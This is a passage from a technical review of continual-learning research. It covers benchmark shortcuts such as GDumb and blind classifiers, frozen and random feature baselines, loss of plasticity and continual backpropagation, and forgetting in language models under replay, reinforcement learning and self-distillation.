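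GDumb lost clearly on CIFAR-100, where its buffer held only 13 to 20 images per class. In the single-pass version, plain replay scored eight points higher with a buffer of the same size, so those networks had learned something from the stream that they could not have learned from the buffer alone. On Tiny ImageNet, GDumb went from well behind PackNet to just ahead when the buffer doubled. It used a different network in that test, so small gaps mean little.

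In another version of the CIFAR-100 test, the first task had 50 classes and the other 50 then arrived one at a time. GDumb averaged 58.4% over all stages, compared with 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods like BiC and iCaRL deteriorate over many small tasks. GDumb's own score is puzzling, though, because it ended both versions with 2,000 images of 100 classes, and that buffer gave only 24.1% in the first version. Averaging over stages with at least 50 classes should not raise the score that much.

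Even without that result, GDumb shows that learning from the stream did not earn higher scores on several popular benchmarks. These benchmarks divide one dataset into groups of classes, and the images of a given class look much the same whenever they arrive. A learner therefore needs little more than a small random sample from each class, and using the other images can easily do more harm than good.

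### The cost of training at test time

The usual objection to GDumb is that it delays training until the test. Prabhu and colleagues report a training time of 60 seconds on the single-pass CIFAR-100 test, compared with 449 for A-GEM on a faster processor. But 60 seconds is the time to train one network. Testing after each of the 17 tasks would require training 17 networks, which could take up to 17 minutes, though the early ones would be quicker if their buffers were not yet full.

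A system that people use while it learns can't stop to train for a minute before each answer. GDumb could answer with its latest network instead, but that network could not recognize classes that arrived after it was trained. GDumb is therefore a poor design for a system that has to respond at any moment, though it is a good check on a benchmark that tests only at the end of a task. Prabhu and colleagues did not claim that it solves continual learning.

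GDumb also has to store raw images. *FETCH* (2024) keeps the same sampler but stores compressed features from a fixed pretrained network, and retrains only the classification layers after each task.

### Guessing a location without looking at the photograph

Newer benchmarks avoid GDumb's shortcut by testing the learner continuously on data in its natural order. CLOC consists of about 39 million photographs in the order people uploaded them to Flickr. For each photograph, the learner predicts which of roughly 700 regions it was taken in, receives the correct answer, and can then train on the image before the next one arrives. The share of correct predictions is its online accuracy, meant to show how quickly the learner adapts.

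Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found a shortcut here too. Neighboring photographs often have the same label, probably because people upload several pictures from one place together. A "blind classifier" exploits this by predicting the most common label among the last K images, without using the image it is classifying.

Suppose 70% of the images in a stream have the same place label as the image before. A learner that always repeats the previous label scores 70%. A learner that ignores the order and recognizes the place in 60% of the images would rank below it, although only the second has learned anything about places.

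On CLOC, the blind classifier scored 17% with K = 10, while random guessing scored 2%. On CGLM, a similar stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, repeating the last label scored 50%, while random guessing scored 0.01%.

Hammoud and colleagues then showed that a neural network can exploit the same pattern. Their OverAdapt learner trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, always on the most recent images. The table compares it with a network that trains all its layers on random images from the whole past. The last two columns show accuracy after the stream ends, on separate test images from the whole stream.

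| Learner | Online accuracy, CGLM | Online accuracy, CLOC | Whole stream, CGLM | Whole stream, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Training on random past images | 34% | 14% | 42% | 18% |

OverAdapt's online accuracy on CGLM was more than 30 points higher than that of the best published method, but by the end it had lost almost everything it had learned about earlier images. Hammoud and colleagues argue that much of the apparent adaptation was only overfitting to the latest labels, whereas researchers had previously explained such results as a trade-off between plasticity and retention.

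### Testing slightly further in the future

Their remedy is near-future accuracy, which skips the next S images and tests the learner on the one after that. If each image in the invented stream above has a 70% chance of continuing the current run of identical labels, the chance that the run lasts ten more images is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the latest label is almost useless for predicting the tenth image.

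The shift S should be no larger than necessary, because the data may change over a longer shift and the test would then measure something other than adaptation. Hammoud and colleagues therefore chose the smallest S at which the blind classifier did no better than random guessing, which was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC.

The change reversed the ranking. On CGLM, learners trained on the latest images lost about 70 points and fell well behind those trained on random past images, whose scores stayed about the same. With a generous computing budget, a method designed to remember old classes did best, scoring 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. Methods that retained more from the past also tended to do better on images from the near future, so adapting and remembering conflicted less than they had appeared to when measured by online accuracy.

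Whether to remove the correlations depends on what the system is for. If an application receives photographs in bursts from the same place, using the previous label is sensible and online accuracy measures the right thing. But online accuracy is a bad measure of whether the learner's image recognition has kept up with a changing world.

### Frozen features

A third check comes from *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It uses an image model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of photographs, with all its weights frozen. For each class, the method averages the features that the model extracts from the training images. It then gives a new image the label of the class whose average is nearest to the image's features. iCaRL uses the same rule, but its features keep changing.

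Every method in the table started from the same pretrained model, and L2P trains prompts for it. GDumb and replay stored 50 images per class, or 5,000 in total for ImageNet-R.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CoRe50 | Five datasets | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, nearest average | 83.7% | 83.2% | 79.8% | 55.6% |
| L2P | 83.8% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 61.6% |
| EWC | 47.0% | 74.8% | 50.9% | 35.0% |
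| GDumb | 81.7% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 65.9% |
| Replay | 82.5% | 80.1% | 84.3% | 65.2% |
| Joint training | 90.9% | not available | 93.9% | 79.1% |

On CIFAR-100, the frozen model came within 0.2 points of L2P and beat replay without storing any images. It scored highest on CoRe50, a domain-incremental test in which the same 50 objects appear in new surroundings. The nearest-average rule was essential. An ordinary output layer trained on the CIFAR-100 tasks in sequence, on top of frozen features, reached only 17.7% accuracy because it forgot earlier tasks.

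CIFAR-100 shows everyday objects and animals, much like the pretraining photographs, so the frozen model could tell most of its classes apart before the stream began. ImageNet-R shows the same kinds of object in the form of cartoons, graffiti or origami, and on it the frozen model scored six points below L2P and ten below replay. Janson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks for pretrained models need data that differ more from the pretraining data. Otherwise a high score may reflect the pretraining more than the continual learning method.

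### Random features

Pretraining can't explain the results of Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*. Their learner, RanDumb, turns an image's pixels x into a long list of features using random vectors ω, which it draws before seeing any data and never changes:

φ(x) = [cos(ω₁·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_D·x), sin(ω_D·x)] / √D

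It keeps a running average μ of these features for each class, and one matrix S that records how the features vary together. It assigns an image to the class with the smallest value of

(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

The matrix gives less weight to directions in which the features vary widely. RanDumb processes each image once and stores none. Since averages don't depend on the order of the data, its final predictions are the same for any task order. It can also make predictions at any time.

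The next table shows accuracy when classes arrived one at a time and each learner made a single pass. PEC was the strongest earlier method.

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 500 | 84.4% | 40.6% | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| GDumb | 500 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 8.2% | not available |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% | 17.7% |
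| Joint training, one pass | all | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% | 25.3% |

RanDumb beat PEC on three of the four datasets. Random functions of raw pixels describe photographs poorly, and RanDumb scored only 28.6% on CIFAR-100, so the networks that lost to it had learned very little of use from their single pass. The result is weaker evidence about learners with large buffers or many passes, and the paper limits its claim accordingly.

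The same paper replaced the random features with frozen pretrained ones and again added classes one at a time. The accuracy of most prompt-based methods collapsed. SLCA, which keeps training the whole network, tied with the frozen model on CIFAR-100 (86.8%) but scored only 54.2% on ImageNet-R, against the frozen model's 64.9%. Joint training beat the frozen model by only 2.6 points on bird species, but by 21.7 on ImageNet-R and 28.6 on ImageNet-A, another collection of difficult photographs. The last two datasets therefore leave much more room for a method that learns better features to improve on the frozen model.

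### How newer methods compare

Newer methods beat GDumb when the buffer is small. With 100 stored images on CIFAR-10, *Random Representations* lists 57.8% for OnPro, a 2023 method that relies on heavy image augmentation, and 23.3% for GDumb. With 1,000 images, GDumb still beat VR-MCL, a recent meta-learning method, by 61.2% to 56.5%. VR-MCL did better on CIFAR-100 (19.5% against 18.1%) and much better on Tiny ImageNet (13.3% against 4.6%).

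Frozen features are harder to beat, and some of the strongest newer methods build on them. RanPAC, which adapts the pretrained model only on the first task and then adds random features, scored 69.4% on ImageNet-R against the plain frozen model's 64.9%, but only 57.3% against 67.1% on types of car. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) kept the features of every past image and gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbors. On CLOC and CGLM, the online accuracy of this method was more than 20 points higher than that of methods that kept training their networks. Part of that lead came from the repeated labels. Hammoud and colleagues found that plain replay had better near-future accuracy on CLOC, even with a tight computing budget.

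*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024) describes a model that scored far higher than the blind classifier on CLOC. The model takes a window of recent images and labels as input before each prediction, and keeps training its weights. It reached 70% online accuracy with a frozen image model, and 67% when it learned its image features from scratch. Without the images it scored 18%, about the same as the blind classifier, and without the window it scored 19%. The gain therefore came from combining the images with the window, presumably by matching each new photograph to similar recent ones.

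These scores still measure performance on the next image. Bornschein and colleagues note that CLOC's creators filtered out some short-term correlations, and that later papers, including their own, dropped the filter. The main experiments used a window of 512 images, so testing 16,384 images ahead would probably remove much of the benefit.

Recent papers still use such checks. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared DSDM, a published method, with a simple learner that takes features from a frozen pretrained network and picks the class with the nearest average. The simple learner was slightly better on CIFAR-10 (77.2% against 76.0%) and clearly better on CoRe50, but worse on CIFAR-100. The paper also constructed a dataset that can't be classified correctly from the pretrained features, so a frozen network can't be a general solution.

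Most benchmarks put related classes from one dataset into each task, which can give the learner a clue about the task. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead mixed classes from different datasets within every task. They implemented 19 methods in one library and tested them with such tasks, with a single pass over the data and with a common memory limit. Many representative methods lost a significant part of their accuracy.

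## Continual ImageNet and networks that lose the ability to learn

GDumb trains a new network before every test, which is wasteful but avoids loss of plasticity, a problem separate from forgetting. A network that keeps training on a long stream can become worse and worse at learning, until it does badly even on its current task.

In the accuracy matrix, forgetting lowers the entries below the diagonal, while loss of plasticity lowers the later entries on the diagonal. The later diagonal entries also fall if later tasks are harder, so an experiment needs tasks of equal difficulty or a fresh network for comparison. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used both designs in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They also trained a simulated robot for much longer than usual.

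### Thousands of pairs of photographs

Continual ImageNet is a long series of tasks, each of which is to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as stop signs and school buses. The classes form 499,500 possible pairs, which appear in random order, so late tasks are on average no harder than early ones. For each task, the network makes 250 passes over 1,200 small images, for a total of 3,000 weight updates, and is then tested on 200 new images of the same two classes. It is never tested on earlier pairs. Each new task starts with the weights of the two output units set to zero and the rest of the network unchanged.

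With ordinary training, the network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen to about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. The linear network doesn't decline because it has only output weights, so resetting them resets the whole network.

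The next experiment used CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer network. Training began with five classes and added five more at each of 19 later stages. Unlike in most class-incremental tests, the network kept training on all the old classes too, so forgetting played little part. Accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, even for a new network, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The network with earlier training was more accurate up to 40 classes. After that it became less accurate than the new network, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

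In the third experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, so the ant had to adapt its walk each time. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when friction stayed the same, rewards rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The ant forgot a good way of walking that it had already found, and its failure to learn another one shows the loss of plasticity.

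### Dead units, large weights and redundant features

To see what had changed inside the networks, Dohare and colleagues trained smaller networks on up to 800 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. Performance rose over the first tasks and then declined, and three other changes accompanied the decline.

Some units in these networks died, meaning that they output zero for every image. A unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every image, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so training cannot revive it. Up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks. Rupam Mahmood, one of the researchers, told the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute that the share can reach 90% over long training.

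The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. *SingularClip* (2026) describes another effect, in networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights. Doubling the weights in such a network halves the gradient, so each step is half as large while the weights are twice as large, and the relative change is only a quarter as big.

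Finally, the units became more alike. Effective rank measures roughly how many independent features a layer provides. To calculate it, take the singular values of the layer's outputs (the strengths of their independent directions), divide each by their sum to get shares pₖ, and compute

Effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer like that may be enough for the current task but provides little that the network can use to learn the next one.

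*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, 2026) shows mathematically how dead and duplicate units can trap a network. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradient, so ordinary training never separates them. Compressing features into fewer dimensions helps a network generalize on a fixed task, but the paper finds that it also steers the network toward these traps. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) reports a related warning sign. Before networks fail, the loss at the start of a new task has few useful directions of curvature left.

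These changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Networks trained with dropout had about the same share of dead units, weight size and effective rank as networks trained the ordinary way, but they lost more plasticity.

### Replacing the least useful units

A new network has small, varied weights and few dead units. Continual backpropagation tries to keep some of that freshness by replacing a few units at a time. After each ordinary training update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

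1. Add one to the age of each unit and update its utility, u, using the size of its output h and of its outgoing weights w:

   u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

2. Count the units older than a set age, multiply the count by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, choose the least useful of these older units and subtract 1 from the total.
4. Give the chosen unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

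The replacement rate is tiny. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.00001, so a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

Suppose one unit has an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1, while another has an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Their contributions to utility are 0.03 and 2. Removing the weaker unit changes the inputs of the next layer by only 0.02 and 0.01. Its replacement has no effect on the output at first, because its outgoing weights are zero. Training can still change those weights, because their gradient depends on the unit's output. Once they are nonzero, training can change the incoming weights too. Without the age threshold, the algorithm would replace the new unit immediately, before this could happen, because its utility starts at zero.

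With continual backpropagation, the network kept its plasticity in all three main experiments, although the robot experiment also needed slight weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, its final accuracy was only slightly better than that of a completely reset network. But because it had kept something useful from earlier tasks, it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for the reset network.

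### Other remedies

Shrink and perturb combines weight decay with small random changes to all the weights. The table compares it with other methods on shuffled digits. Adam is a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, and online normalization rescales each unit's output using running statistics.

| Method | Learning on later tasks | Dead units | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
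| Ordinary training | declines | increase | falls |
| Weight decay | declines less | increase | falls |
| Shrink and perturb | hardly declines | fewer, but still many | lower than with ordinary training |
| Online normalization | better at first, then worse than ordinary training | fewer at first, then more | higher at first, then lower |
| Adam | declines severely | about 60% | drops early |
| Continual backpropagation | does not decline | almost none | stays high |

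Shrink and perturb worked well only within a narrow range of noise levels. Too much noise made the loss of plasticity worse, and too little had no effect.

How well weight decay worked depended on the test. On Continual ImageNet, it let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The standard CIFAR-100 system lost plasticity even though it included weight decay and batch normalization. For the walking ant, weight decay prevented the decline only when it was so strong that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues found that resetting individual weights preserved plasticity in a wider variety of settings than resetting whole units (*Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*, 2025).

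Dohare and colleagues did not test layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values separately for each input and is standard in language models. Layer normalization can keep units active, but it does not fully prevent loss of plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined it with periodic resets in simulated walking and running tasks with noisy observations. Plasticity still dropped after each reset, whereas with resets alone the drops eventually became negligible.

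### Why short benchmarks miss the problem

Stopping these experiments early would have reversed some of their conclusions. At 40 CIFAR-100 classes, training on earlier classes still looked like an advantage. PPO's performance on the simulated ant peaked at about 3 million steps, which is roughly how long researchers typically train it. Online normalization would also have looked better than ordinary training in a short test on shuffled digits.

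The amount of training matters as well as the number of tasks. The CIFAR-100 experiment had only 20 stages, but the network made about 1.05 million updates, compared with 10,000 in the comparison of the three test settings on pairs of digits. When Dohare and colleagues changed the pixel shuffle only once per million examples, performance still declined over 48 million examples. A benchmark with five to twenty tasks and little training on each is therefore very unlikely to reveal the problem.

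Tuning on a short stream can favor settings that do poorly later. On Continual ImageNet, networks trained with some step sizes did well on the first two tasks but later did worse than the linear network, so a researcher who tuned on those two tasks might choose one of those step sizes. Dohare and colleagues instead chose the settings for their remedies by average accuracy over 5,000 tasks, which is a better guide to performance on long streams.

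*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most of this research relies on sudden task changes, which may not reflect real use. This objection applies to Continual ImageNet and the shuffled digits, but not to the ant on a floor with constant friction. Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in a small prediction problem whose inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time, though the network they trained had only five hidden units.

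### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. Vietnamese was not one of the eight languages, so it was new to the model at every test.

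All the models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, despite having both layer normalization and weight decay. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The researchers estimate the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins as

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

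The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden switches cannot be the only cause. But the effect was small, and even the largest model was tiny by current standards. The experiment also compared each model with itself after one cycle rather than with a new network, so it shows that the models became worse at learning, but not that a new network would have done better. Dead units don't fully explain the decline. The model with 12 million parameters declined most, but its share of nearly inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

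Networks again lose less of their ability to learn when the sequence of tasks is short. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on three tasks in turn, with 20 passes over each, and found that later tasks were only mildly harder to learn.

Too much training on a single task can also leave a language model hard to improve. Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared 2 and 32 passes over the worked solutions for a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests.

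| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes, then partial restoration | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The model with 32 passes performed slightly better before reinforcement learning but worse after it. It had become so confident in its predictions that it gave very little probability to alternatives. To restore it, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model, then reset the units that contributed most to the overconfident predictions. This lowered the model's score by almost half at first, but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes research in which reinforcement learning itself narrowed a model's outputs in this way and left weaker gradients for further training.

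Earlier rewards can also affect later learning. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical small models on a simple two-turn game. One copy in each pair earned rewards that depended on its answers, and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. On a new task, the copies whose answers had affected their rewards improved by 4.0 percentage points more on average, and they improved more in all eight pairs. Copies trained without rewards learned about as slowly as those with unrelated rewards, so the difference mainly reflects a benefit of control rather than damage from lacking it. Ordinary evaluations could easily miss a smaller difference in plasticity because they test what a model can do now, not how fast it can learn.

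### Sutton and Javed's case for learning without end

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who helped develop continual backpropagation, thinks AI systems should never stop learning. In July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton had left John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He co-founded the new company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, who had worked on OML.

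Their argument starts from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation, and the best approximation changes as the agent's situation does. In the small prediction problem with slowly changing inputs, for example, the learner had five hidden units, while the network that generated the correct answers had 100. No fixed set of weights could fit every situation, so the learner had to keep adjusting. A model that stops training before release cannot keep adjusting its weights.

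Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's proposed agent design. Every part of the agent learns continually. The agent also learns a separate step size for each weight and keeps creating new abstractions from its experience.

Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to the episode summary, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The ant experiment offers some support. On a floor with constant friction, standard PPO lost a good way of walking, while PPO with continual backpropagation and weight decay kept improving. But the ant practiced the same skill throughout, so the experiment did not test whether it could keep a skill it no longer used.

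In their 2024 study, Dohare and colleagues state that continual backpropagation, in its current form, does not tackle forgetting. Continual ImageNet and the CIFAR-100 experiment don't test for it either, since the first rarely repeats a pair of classes and never tests old pairs, and the second kept training the network on its old classes. The algorithm could even make forgetting worse, because it measures a unit's utility on current data and so may replace a unit that matters only for an old task. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure that accounts for which units were useful in the past, but they did not test one.

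Progressive networks and replay already reduce forgetting, but progressive networks grow with each task and replay requires stored data. Chan proposes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that a model could use its context to work out which task it is doing and then update its weights more selectively. None of this work shows that an agent of fixed size can learn indefinitely and keep everything, and the big world hypothesis makes that unlikely, because an agent much smaller than its world has to give up some knowledge to make room for more. At best, such an agent could learn to forget what it is least likely to need.

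## Language models trained on one task after another

A large language model can already translate, write code and answer questions on thousands of subjects before it is trained further. All of these abilities count as its "old task", and nobody has a complete list of them. The people doing the further training usually don't have the original data either. They estimate forgetting by comparing the model's scores on a few general benchmarks before and after the new training.

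Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, turned this into a formula. If R(0,i) is the original model's score on benchmark i and R(t,i) is its score after t new tasks, the change in general ability over M benchmarks is

(1/M) Σᵢ [R(t,i) − R(0,i)]

This measure resembles backward transfer, but it compares the model with its starting point. If the model loses an ability that none of the M benchmarks tests, the result doesn't change.

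Further training can happen at several stages. Continued pretraining uses large amounts of ordinary text, usually to update the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning comes later and uses examples of particular tasks or human preferences. Hou and colleagues point out that each round can damage what earlier rounds achieved. For example, InstructGPT lost some abilities when OpenAI trained it on human preferences. OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing in pretraining data, which is a form of replay.

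### Updating a model with new web pages

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it during pretraining, so a finished model learns new text slowly if training continues at the final rate. Raising the rate again speeds up learning but also moves the weights further from values that suit the old text. Ibrahim and colleagues combined a higher rate with replay of a small amount of the original data. Hou and colleagues report that models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned new text this way with almost no decline in performance on the old text.

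That work used only a few rounds of training. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested 114 rounds, one for each monthly web crawl they collected from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month and then on about 2.9 billion from each later month, for a total of 440 billion. Training a new model from scratch about every two years instead took seven models and 1.16 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as much computation.

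The table gives the average loss per token relative to a reference model trained on all the months together. Lower is better. A value of 0.08 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 8% less probability than the reference model does.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Lower peak learning rate each month | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
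| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half new and half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new and half old, with lower peak rate each month | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| New model every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replay with a falling learning rate almost matched the retrained models on older text and beat them on current text. Part of that lead comes from monthly updates, since the latest retrained model could be nearly two years old. Continual training needed more data than the reference model to do this well. With the same 220 billion tokens, it still had a gap of 0.025 on older months.

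Giving every month an equal share of the training tokens works badly over a long stream, because by the last month only about 26 million of the 2.9 billion tokens would be new. The best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was 30 times lower than in the initial pretraining, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had recommended returning to a similar rate. Li and colleagues think the results differ because their training rounds were smaller and more frequent.

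Whether replay helps depends on the subject. It improved predictions of mathematics answers and of the documentation for NumPy, an established programming library. But it made predictions worse for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library.

The forgetting barely affected scores on general benchmarks. On 22 standard tests, the final model scored 49.6 with no protection against forgetting and 50.1 with the better of the two plain replay methods, while a retrained model scored 50.6. A developer who looked only at these scores might conclude that replay was hardly worth the effort.

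### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Developers commonly teach a trained model new skills by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much the two methods make a model forget.

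The researchers trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six general benchmarks and the robot-control model on opening and closing drawers.

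Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task, so that neither method would seem to cause less forgetting only because the model had learned less. As the new skill improved, scores on old skills hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop in the old scores, while for chemistry and tool use the largest drops came as the model approached high accuracy on the new task.

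The amount of forgetting tracked how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y the probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it π(y), then

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

Suppose a model answers "What is two plus two?" with "4" 80% of the time and "four" 20% of the time. If training changes this to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If every training example says "four" and the model ends up answering "4" 1% of the time and "four" 99% of the time, the divergence is about 3.19. Reinforcement learning that rewards both answers equally does not push the model toward either one, so the divergence stays at zero.

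Suppose the original model says "4" 40% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and something wrong the other 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces. If it removes the wrong answers and scales up the correct ones in proportion, the model ends at 80% "4" and 20% "four". The KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), is then ln 2, or 0.69, which is the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. For a model that always says "four", it is ln 10, or 2.30.

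Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the solution closest to the original model. The proof explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it for a real language model, because neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. The proof also measures closeness by KL(π‖π₀), while KL(π₀‖π) was the better predictor of forgetting.

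### Testing the explanation

To test the idea with many training runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that had learned to recognize clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many ways to be right. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights explained only 58%, even when changes to weights with high Fisher information counted for more, as they do in EWC.

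They then calculated labels that were always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the network's original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting therefore depends more on the answers a model learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

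Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the chemistry task. Models trained with a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as those trained with the full version. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. These results support the view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because it trains a model on its own outputs, which is known as on-policy training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation.

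KL divergence explains 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models, compared with 96% in the small network. The textbook quotes only the second figure, which makes the evidence for language models look stronger than it is. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why a large change on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

In their tests, supervised fine-tuning on chemistry had much the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. By contrast, Li and colleagues found slightly less forgetting with 3 billion parameters than with 1 billion, but adding replay helped far more than the extra size.

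### Self-distillation from worked examples

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and developers often have only a set of good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use such examples while still training on the model's own outputs. Their method, SDFT, gives the same model two roles. The teacher sees the question and a worked example answer, while the student sees only the question. Each update has three steps:

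1. The student writes an answer to the question.
2. At each position in that answer, the program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

If the student gives the correct tool name a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the update raises the student's probability. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves too. Freezing the teacher's weights limited the student's improvement, and immediately copying the student's weights to the teacher made training unstable.

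The method works only if seeing an example makes the model a good teacher without changing its answers too much. On the tool-use task, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without examples and 100% with them. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

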